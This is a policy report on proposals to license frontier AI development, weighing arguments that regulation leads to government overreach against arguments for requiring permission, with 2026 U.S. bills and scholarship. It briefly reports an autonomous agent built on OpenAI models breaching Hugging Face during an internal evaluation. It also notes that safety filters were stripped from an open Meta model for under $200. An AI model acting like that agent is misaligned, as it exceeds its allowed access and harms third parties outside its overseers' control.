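# Government Overreach in AI Regulation and Enforcement Against Unlicensed AI Development

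## What an AI license would cover, and what counts as overreach

AI licensing would require companies to get government permission before building, using or selling the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Supporters want this because they think a mistake with these systems could kill a great many people. Opponents expect officials to use the power beyond its purpose. They also argue that to enforce a ban on unlicensed work, the state must be able to find and stop that work, which means intruding on private developers.

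Suppose a company trains a powerful model in a data center without asking anyone for permission, and nobody has been harmed. If the government wants to stop the project, what officials may do depends on what the law forbids, and many proposals for an AI license would not forbid what this company did.

### Training, compute and thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they pass large amounts of text, images or other data through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. One such computation is called a training run. "Compute" means either the calculating work a run takes or the hardware that does it. The work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

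Lawmakers who want to regulate only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later retraining of the same model toward the total. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would take about 7,900 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. A developer can therefore work out before a run starts whether the law will apply, and a run of that size needs a large physical installation.

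Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who favor licensing, concede in *Frontier AI Regulation* that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn only a proxy for the risk. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.2-fold a year. A developer whose runs grew at that pace from a hundredth of the threshold would cross it in a little over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the threshold but never lower it. That protects small developers from a gradual expansion of the rule, but the rule would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

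### Licenses, registration and audits

A license is government permission to do something that is illegal without it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calls it "an act of exclusion" because anyone without the permit must stay out. Registration is a duty to tell the government about an activity, without having to wait for an answer. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows stated safety rules.

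The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies on registration and audits. A developer would have to register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would not need permission to train or sell anything. The bill would license only the private organizations that assess the very largest developers.

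A license differs from similar requirements in what happens when officials do nothing. A company that needs a license has to wait, while one that only has to register can go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release. This would be a compulsory test rather than a license, because the evaluator could not block the release and the developer could ship once a deadline had passed. If the agency were understaffed, the test would become a formality.

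Emergency stop orders also leave a company free to act until officials intervene. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Such an order could restrict a company's internal work as much as any license could, but the government would bear the burden of proof. Anderljung and Korinek want developers to bear it, at least for the riskiest systems, because the industry knows far more about its models than a regulator does.

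### Before training, before internal use or before release

A state could require a company to get permission before training a model, using it internally, or releasing it to others. The stage it chooses determines whether "unlicensed development" is an offense.

Release is the most common point at which to require approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The U.S. Senate text of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing program. The company in the opening example could train its model and keep it on its own servers without breaking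 either prohibition, though the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would still require it to take part in the program and hand over technical material on request.

Internal use matters because a model can do work, such as writing software or helping to build the next model, and cause damage long before customers see it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Two days after the disclosure, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful systems. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing,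 so as worded it seems not to cover the breach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would close part of this gap. Hashim and colleagues report that it would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment.

Few proposals extend to training. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw the development of systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced development until a new regulator has rules and a review process in place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a milder outline on November 30, 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block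 models that independent testing finds unsafe. The assessment would not itself be a permit to train. The SAFE AI Act would let the federal testing center CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Anderljung and Korinek proposed licenses for deployment and only "potentially" for development.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies rather than individual models. Under her framework, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A company without a charter could not lawfully operate, regardless of what it was training.

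The objection about intrusion may defeat a rule against unlicensed training without defeating a rule against unlicensed release. Officials can begin enforcing a release rule by looking at what is on the market, but to enforce a training rule they must find out who is training what inside private data centers.

### From Altman's testimony to December 2026

The American debate took its present form in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses, as quoted by Brookings. The phrase "any effort" left open whether the requirement would apply to training or only to release. In the same year, a New York bill would have required both registration and licensing for high-risk advanced systems (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8195*,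 2023). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did not require a license, but developers had to report models above 10²⁶ operations to the government. Anderljung and Korinek objected that officials who learned of a dangerous release would still have no clear power to prevent it. A month later, Brookings accepted the agency and the safety standards but rejected the license because it would favor the companies that already dominated the market. By the summer of 2026, something close to licensing existed without a statute. The Center for American Progress points to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched as a limited preview at the government's request and released broadly after the administration agreed.

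As of December 4, 2026, no federal statute requires a license to train, use or release an AI model. Tam, in *United States*, describes federal policy as largely voluntary, while California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure, incident-reporting or audit duties. Of the competing bills in Congress, Hashim and colleagues count three as serious: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each includes a power to block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that combined a blocking power with an override of state AI laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress sits in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe Democratic majorities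 in both chambers of that Congress.

### Three tests of overreach

In this report, "overreach" means using regulatory power in a way that covers more than the stated danger requires, intrudes more than necessary, or serves a purpose other than addressing that danger. Each part of this definition gives a test for overreach. People often use the word more loosely, for any regulation they dislike.

A rule fails on *scope* if it covers people or activities that it doesn't need to cover to address the danger. A license meant for models that could help someone build a biological weapon would fail if it also applied to a university lab training a small model to recognize birdsong. Loose definitions make this more likely. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet say how many firms would need a charter.

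*Means* concerns whether a less intrusive method would work. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model will help a user write malicious software. If its testers could find out by querying the model on the developer's servers, demanding a copy of the weights goes too far. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to supply code, training data and weights on request. That is a deep intrusion but not always an excessive one, because an examiner may have to retrain a model to learn whether a thief could remove its safeguards that way.

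The *purpose* test is whether officials use the power only for its authorized ends. A regulator that held up a safe model because its developer had criticized the president would fail, even if the law's scope and methods were sound. This failure is the hardest to prove, since officials can nearly always offer a safety reason. An openly declared second aim is different, because a legislature may give an agency more than one job. Jayapal's charters would require union representatives on company boards and would keep AI companies out of search and social media. These requirements have little to do with whether a model is safe, but she says so plainly. An agency overreaches when it uses a power that Congress granted for safety to pursue something Congress did not authorize.

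The tests do not settle every dispute about overreach, because the answers depend on how much danger one thinks AI poses. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Someone worried about harm on that scale is much more likely to call a ban on unlicensed training excessive than someone who expects uncontrolled AI to threaten everyone alive.

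### Inevitable, or likely without checks?

The claim that government will overreach has a strong and a weak version, and its defenders do not always say which they mean. The strong version is that every AI regulator will overreach, however carefully legislators design it. If that is true, the details of the bills hardly matter, and the only question left is whether AI is dangerous enough to justify accepting the abuse. The weak version is that overreach is likely unless something checks it, such as a court, an expiry date or a narrow statute, so someone who believes it can still vote for a license.

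A single regulator with real power to forbid would disprove the strong claim if it passed all three tests over many years and through at least one crisis. Defenders of the claim can always reply that the abuse has not happened yet, but unless they set a time limit, no evidence could count against them. A list of abuses, however long, cannot prove the claim, because its defenders would also need to show a mechanism of abuse that no design can block.

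The weak claim is about how often regulators overreach, so single cases are weaker evidence against it. It would be less plausible if regulators with few checks mostly stayed within their limits. It would also be less plausible if regulators under strict checks overreached just as often as the rest, though that result would lend support to the strong claim and wouldn't help the case for licensing.

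Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill also bars every other department and agency from suspending one. If Congress enacted such a limit and officials used an older law to get around it, the strong claim would be much stronger. The events of 2026 don't test this, because no such limit existed when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA notes. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government relied on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process, and it concludes that Congress should legislate as soon as possible. Believers in the strong claim conclude from the same conduct that Congress should give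 such officials no further powers.

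## The case that government overreach is inevitable

People who hold the strong claim, that any AI regulator will overreach however carefully legislators design it, can build their case on four premises:

1. Agencies and emergencies expand government power, and part of the expansion outlasts the emergency.
2. Large companies shape the rules that regulators apply to them.
3. People can copy software, and computers are everywhere, so nobody can stop unlicensed development without watching a great many people.
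4. Licensing concentrates AI in the state and a few firms, which is dangerous however well officials behave.

Economists developed the ideas about agencies and industry influence decades before anyone proposed an AI license. The points about surveillance and concentration come mostly from technology writers responding to the 2023 licensing proposals.

### 1. Agencies and emergencies expand power

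*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, traces most of the U.S. government's growth, which came in bursts, to the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. According to Econlib's summary of the book, the government raised taxes, launched programs and took on regulatory powers in each crisis. It later gave up much of the added power, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect and divided it into five phases: normal times, expansion, a mature stage of the crisis, retrenchment, and a new normal in which the government has more power than it started with.

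After a crisis, government does not shrink all the way back, partly because the new bureaus and budgets remain. The F. A. Hayek Program, which draws on Higgs's work, adds that crises change what citizens expect of government. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs emphasizes the role of opportunists inside and outside the state who use an emergency to push through their own plans.

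Higgs cared less about how much a government spends than about what it can force people to do. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of his book, quotes his view that the essence of government is "coercive power", which its size rarely reflects. This distinction matters for AI because a government can stop a model while spending very little, so its budget would not show the increase in its power. According to War on the Rocks, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license to provide two of its models to any foreign person. The company concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone.

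William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) explains how agencies grow even without a crisis. It assumes that an agency's head wants the largest possible budget and that the legislature can't see what the agency's work really costs. Suppose an AI agency inspects training runs. The first inspection is worth $100,000 to the public, each later one is worth $1,000 less than the last, and every inspection costs $60,000. The agency should stop at about 40, because further inspections cost more than they are worth. But the total value of all inspections stays above their total cost until the agency reaches about 80. If the agency can make Congress a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can get funding for twice the right number. The factor of two comes from Niskanen's simplified assumptions, and he later accepted that officials care more about money they can spend freely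 than about their total budget.

Some critics already see the pattern in AI policy. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the Trump administration began with a hands-off approach and sixteen months later was reportedly planning a government review of models before release. The apparent trigger was Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* uses the term "securitisation" for officials recasting an issue as an existential threat, which lets them justify exceptional measures and leave decisions to fewer people. Hall (2025) describes how she and Christopher Coyne extended Higgs's model to several simultaneous emergencies, with nuclear weapons as the example. AI could fit that version well, since an official could cite cyberattacks, biological weapons and competition with China at once.

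However, governments sometimes give up powers, and even abolish the agencies that held them. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 to decide which airlines could fly which routes, and closed it at the start of 1985. Encryption is a closer parallel to AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 and written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how the U.S. government put export controls on encryption software, proposed mandatory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose AI licensing, so they had no reason to understate how long such controls last.

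AI policy has both loosened and tightened. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) notes that President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. Trump's own order of June 2026, which replaced a more ambitious draft he had withdrawn, set up a voluntary testing framework and specified that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department made its demand to Anthropic that same month, so a government can disclaim a power in one document while using a very similar one under another law.

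Defenders of the ratchet reply that such reversals are exceptions to a rising trend. In *Endogenous Ratcheting*, Novak (2025) challenges the idea that recent decades were a time of austerity and discusses evidence that crises leave the public sector permanently larger. She may well be right about government's overall size, but particular agencies can shrink or disappear even as government grows, so we can't infer from the trend what every AI regulator will do.

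### 2. Incumbents shape the rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because the state can keep competitors out, which they can't do alone. A company with a lot at stake will pay for lobbyists, while its customers each lose a little and seldom organize. One of Stigler's tests used the truck weight limits American states set in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where rail freight traveled long distances, because trucks were little threat to railroads on long hauls. States had an obvious public reason to limit weights, since heavy trucks damage roads, but the limits still followed the interests of politically influential groups. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

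Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules can still attract sincere support. Baptists favored laws against selling liquor on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers favored them because they wanted a day without legal competition. Politicians could help the bootleggers while using the Baptists' moral arguments to justify the laws.

In AI, the Baptists are the researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the largest laboratories. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, and Brookings notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed him. Reason (2023) objected that licensing favors companies that can afford to deal with the bureaucracy, and that these companies can then influence the requirements to keep newcomers out. Narayanan and Kapoor went further that year in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective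 for addressing AI risks*. They saw the lobbying itself as a form of capture that, if successful, would let AI companies dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

The argument returned in September 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan commentary, compares the company to the big Chicago meatpackers. The meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them, and the 1906 law then extended the cost of compliance to their smaller rivals. The comparison shows how OpenAI might gain from regulation, but not whether that is its motive. A company that sincerely feared its own products would also ask for rules, and Yandle's theory cannot be used to distinguish the two motives, because it predicts that regulation will have both sincere and self-interested supporters.

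The July version of the FRONTIER Act would apply its registration and audit duties only to developers with very large AI budgets. This would put the burden on incumbents and spare small entrants, the opposite of what one would expect from Stigler's theory. A license that every developer needed, at the same fixed cost, would fit his theory much better.

It is also hard to predict overreach from capture, because an industry that controls its regulator may want it to do very little. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who imagines a bank's chief executive telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers and that banks should set their own rules against money laundering. She fears rules that are too soft. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, criticizes the voluntary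 commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29 as "tantamount today to no regulation". Whatever its motives, Anthropic used its influence to propose a limit on the state, in a draft bill under which only a judge could halt a model.

Stigler's defenders can answer that the same rule may be lenient toward firms with a hundred compliance lawyers and crushing for a firm with none. They are right, and such a rule would be deliberate overreach because it would protect incumbents in the name of safety. But capture theory predicts only whom a rule will favor. A captured regulator could also let every firm do as it pleases, which may make it useless but is not overreach.

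### 3. Software spreads, so enforcement needs surveillance

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the best-known advocate of the view that government overreach is inevitable. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his warning that only "Orwellian" levels of surveillance could stop developers from training frontier systems without a permit.

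*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) argues that code is harder for inspectors to track than a physical object such as a drone, because anyone can copy it. Data and computing power are also much easier to get than enriched uranium and have far more lawful uses. Harmful and beneficial research look much alike, so inspectors trying to catch the harmful kind would have to monitor all of it in real time. Thierer expects that scientists would then drop useful projects for fear of losing trade secrets or provoking an official who misunderstands their work, while rogue states and criminals would ignore the rules.

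Thierer mainly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that worldwide surveillance and preventive policing might be worth accepting for humanity's survival. No American licensing bill comes close to proposing that. Thierer likens Bostrom's idea to the government's old plan for mandatory backdoors in encryption. That precedent only partly supports the claim that overreach is inevitable, because the government proposed the backdoors but failed to get them.

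Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 essay on domestic licensing starts from the fact that a malicious developer can ignore a license requirement. To catch such developers, a regulator would have data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power, and then investigate those customers. But the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. To keep detecting the same capability, a regulator would have to watch smaller and smaller customers, with what they call "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". They concede that a compute threshold might be more feasible, but they think it would gain a few years at most, and only by giving governments extraordinary powers.

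Howard, an AI researcher and educator, doubted that a threshold could hold even that long. He pointed out that the chips in gaming computers can also train models and that volunteers around the world could link their computers over the internet. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, who studies how governments could use chips to monitor AI training, as conceding that complete enforcement would mean policing personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard thought a rule against unlicensed training would still require such policing.

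Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, makes a similar argument by comparing AI with older weapons technologies. Nuclear programs need enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can see and inspectors can visit. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and large trials leave traces. He argues that AI offers nothing comparable, because from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks the same as running a weather forecast.

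Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that they want to regulate large chip clusters, and that the sceptics' examples are mostly much smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Falcon, an open model whose developers used 384 chips for 60 days. Even if each chip had sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a generous figure for that hardware, the run would have taken about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Koonin's example also falls short. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold only after about 240 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion.

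Howard's volunteers could reach the threshold in principle. If a gaming card did a twentieth of the work of a data-center chip, they would need 600,000 cards to match 30,000 such chips, all running continuously for over three months. Sending data over home connections would add to that time. Howard admits that such a campaign would be difficult to organize. For now, then, a regulator can look for very large installations and leave home computers alone, though how reliably it could find those installations is a separate technical question. This reply depends on dangerous models continuing to need such installations, which falling training costs make less likely.

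Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay relies more on escalation than on infeasibility. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A voluntary test before release ranks low, and they think it could give defenders useful time to prepare. They also regard chip export controls as modest. But they expect that if a government were determined to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, its early measures would fail because openly published models trail the best ones by only a few months. The government would then have to restrict the publication of models and, when that failed too, access to capable models over the internet.

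They ask supporters of such interventions to say in advance where they would stop. The demand is fair, and legislators can partly meet it. No official could lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, so only Congress could extend the rule to smaller training runs. But Congress could do that after an accident, which is when Higgs would expect it to act.

Other countries add to the pressure. Koonin argues that governments keep agreements that are easy to honor and abandon burdensome ones, and that AI brings too much military and economic advantage for restraint to last. Even if the United States policed its own developers perfectly, it would still face models from abroad, and would have to extend its controls abroad or accept that they have gaps. Koonin recommends accepting the gaps. He would require American laboratories to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government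 body to examine in confidence, but would not require approval before release.

### 4. Licensing concentrates AI in the state and a few firms

Howard was replying to a 2023 white paper in which Anderljung, Korinek and others proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee that a pen never will. The only way to make a model "safe" is therefore to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service, such as a chat window. But people inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

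If AI becomes very powerful, Howard continues, everyone who wants wealth or influence will try to gain access to it. Some will steal the weights or bribe an employee. Others will build their own model, spending the roughly $100 million he thought a leading one cost in 2023. Still others will seek jobs at an AI lab or in the government department that decides who may have a model. The licensing board would have the final say over who may build the technology, which he thinks would make it "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

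A board like that is more worrying because AI has so many uses. Reason points out that a regulator of a general-purpose technology could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy. From the New World, a newsletter, compares licensing AI to licensing statistics, a system in which officials inside every company would decide which software and formulas it may use. That worry would be fair if a law covered all AI, but a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would leave nearly every business that uses AI untouched.

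Thierer has moved in the same direction since 2023, accusing some policymakers of answering a hypothetical danger from AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computation and science. Two of his 2026 essays deal with the state as an owner and manager of AI. One of them, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, opposes both outright nationalization and "soft" forms, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies. It also mentions reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in such companies. A government that both licensed AI companies and owned part of them would have an obvious motive to deny licenses to their competitors.

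The second essay, which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman, is R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). It describes the bill, which would create a new cabinet department and impose an open-ended pause, as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. It also argues that Sanders contradicts himself by wanting to pay for public programs out of AI profits while proposing a ban that would shrink them, and it suggests that control may therefore be his real purpose. This is thin evidence of his motive, because a senator can consistently want to halt the most dangerous research and have the public share in whatever the industry earns.

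AI is becoming concentrated without any license, which weakens this premise. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2023 that a few big technology companies stood to gain most from the new models. Howard himself lists causes unrelated to regulation: Google's data, its own chips, and the advantage that a strong model gives in building the next. The argument depends on how much concentration a license would add, which none of these writers estimates. A license could even reduce the leading firms' power if its conditions let outsiders inspect their models.

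It also fits poorly with the premise about surveillance. A license will concentrate AI in a few hands only if somebody enforces it, so it will not do so if developers anywhere can train powerful models undetected. Howard answers that the law would bind honest people but not thieves, rich organizations or foreign states, so ordinary people would be worst off. That position is coherent, but it describes a weak regulator, which is hard to reconcile with fear of an all-powerful one.

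Howard grants that the danger depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress levels off, he writes, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, which he thinks society could live with. He worries about the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. But in that case a mistake by an unlicensed developer would also do the most damage, and his alternative, publishing the models openly, would give that power to careless and malicious people along with everyone else.

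### Do the premises prove that overreach is inevitable?

Hardly any of these writers claims that overreach is inevitable. Higgs limits his account to "modern ideological conditions", and the F. A. Hayek Program stresses that in his framework a crisis alone is not enough. If the outcome depends on what the public believes about government, a public that distrusted official control of AI could prevent overreach. Thierer accepts that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary regulation. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025, he asked Congress to protect AI developers from excessive state laws, which makes sense only if one part of government can restrain another. He does use the word "inevitably" in the June 2026 essay, but about state ownership of AI, which he says would force officials to choose which companies deserve support. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policymakers can either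 invest in resilience, such as better-defended hospitals and power grids, or be forced into harsher measures later.

Koonin unintentionally gives an argument against inevitability. He believes that restraint on AI can't last politically, because doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers all benefit from the technology and will resist. He adds that a laboratory under intolerable supervision could move abroad or publish its work. If he is right, an overreaching regulator would soon face angry voters and departing companies, which would have a good chance of reversing the expansion of its powers.

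Overreach that is only likely becomes close to inevitable over a long enough period. Suppose that an AI regulator has a 5 percent chance of committing a serious abuse in any one year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one abuse in 30 years is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. In that sense overreach is close to inevitable for any institution that can coerce people, including police forces and tax authorities. But the result depends heavily on the regulator's design. If courts, expiry dates and a narrow statute cut the yearly chance to 0.5 percent, the 30-year chance falls to about 14 percent. Nothing in the work of Higgs, Niskanen or Stigler shows the strong claim that design makes no difference.

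Unlike the other premises, the concentration premise describes a harm that licensing could cause without overreach. A licensing board could cover only dangerous models, use the mildest methods that work, keep to its purpose, and still leave four companies in control of AI. People should weigh that concentration as a drawback of licensing even if officials act perfectly.

The surveillance premise comes closest to supporting the strong claim because it doesn't depend on officials being greedy or captured. Even conscientious officials would need to search more widely if dangerous models became cheap to train. But the claim follows only if the government refuses to tolerate any undetected dangerous project. Most laws tolerate some undetected violations, and a licensing system that covered the ten largest developers but missed a few small ones could still be worth having. How many misses a society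 can tolerate depends on how much harm a single one could do. People who believe that one missed model could kill everyone have the strongest reason to want licensing, but they would also find it hardest to say where the search for unlicensed developers should stop.

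## The case that dangerous AI development must be licensed

Defenders of licensing can grant that officials will sometimes abuse the power and still want them to have it, because they think a few companies are taking risks with everybody else's lives. An AI system could cause harm that nobody can undo. Its developer would collect most of the profit but bear only a small part of the harm, and a developer who slowed down to be careful would lose customers to one who didn't. A court could punish a careless developer only after the damage was done. Defenders conclude that a developer should need permission before doing anything that dangerous.

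### Why developers might take too much risk

If a toaster burns down a house, the owner can sue, which gives manufacturers a reason to build safer toasters. Lawsuits work less well as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company worth that much that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay for at most 4 percent of it. The rest would be a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision.

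Company law adds to the problem because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. The same opinion piece argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, bonds or compensation funds will pay the victims. That assumption is fair when a chemical plant explodes, but it fails for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurers or kill the people who would have sued.

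AI executives who expect a catastrophe have a personal reason to prevent one, because it would endanger them too. But an executive willing to risk his own life for a large reward would also be risking the lives of about eight billion other people. He may also believe that a rival will build the system anyway, in which case holding back would lose him the reward and save nobody.

Commercial commitments also make it harder for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's Amodei wrote in September 2026 that developers must slow down, yet Common Dreams reports that his company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of it. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development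 if the technology outran their safeguards. A company that keeps such a promise alone may lose its market to a competitor, so even sincere executives could want a rule that binds every company.

So far, this argument supports some kind of government action, which could be a tax on risky models or compulsory insurance. Supporters of licensing must also argue that some harms are too large or too permanent for any payment to put right.

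### The 2023 white paper

Anderljung, Korinek and 22 co-authors made that claim in the white paper that Howard answered. Several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The group wanted the strictest rules only for models that could do harm too serious for later remedies to be enough. They gave three reasons why a well-meaning developer might fail to stop such a model from doing harm.

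The first reason is that developers do not know everything their models can do. In their 2024 article, Anderljung and Korinek point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that telling it to think step by step made it much more effective. If a useful ability can go unnoticed that long, a dangerous one might too. The second reason is that safeguards fail. Researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's openly published models using less than $200 worth of technical resources.

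The third reason is that models can spread beyond their developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week users had posted them on public websites. A regulator can fine a company for such a leak, but it can't recall the copies. This is the best argument for requiring permission in advance instead of punishing companies afterward, and it is strongest for models whose weights are public or easy to steal. It is weaker when a company keeps its weights secure and offers only a chat service, because the company can then switch the model off.

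The white paper compared AI with other dangerous industries. A drug company must test a medicine before selling it, which resembles a license to release a model. The paper's comparisons for a license to develop one were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and American laboratories holding the most dangerous germs and toxins, which must register and accept inspections. The paper argued that a release license alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally.

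A regulator under their scheme would often approve a model's release. If testers found no severe risk, the developer could release the model without extra restrictions. If testers were unsure, the developer could release it under close monitoring for perhaps a year. A model with some dangerous uses might need safeguards such as identity checks on its users. The developer would have to withhold the model, and perhaps delete it, only if severe risks remained that nobody could reliably reduce.

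They also conceded to critics that a license could concentrate power in the companies that held one, that industry might capture the regulator, and that "narrow political interests" or authoritarian governments might abuse the power to stop a model. They thought regulators might stretch the definition of a dangerous capability over time, and suggested that legislatures write the relevant factors into the statute. But they left others to answer the main question of which checks would keep such a regulator within bounds. They also wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, since none yet seemed dangerous enough to justify it.

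### What advocates have asked for since

Later proposals differ mostly in how early the government could refuse permission. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would first require developers to notify the government of large training runs. Developers would later have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually they might need approval for each run, much as companies do for rocket launches. Belfield wants officials involved this early because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. He expects the rules to affect five to ten companies, which already do most of the necessary planning for their own purposes. His scheme assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power.

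The campaign group ControlAI goes further and wants national regulators to license frontier developers before, during and after development. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would in effect create a permit to work on advanced systems that fall short of its outright ban.

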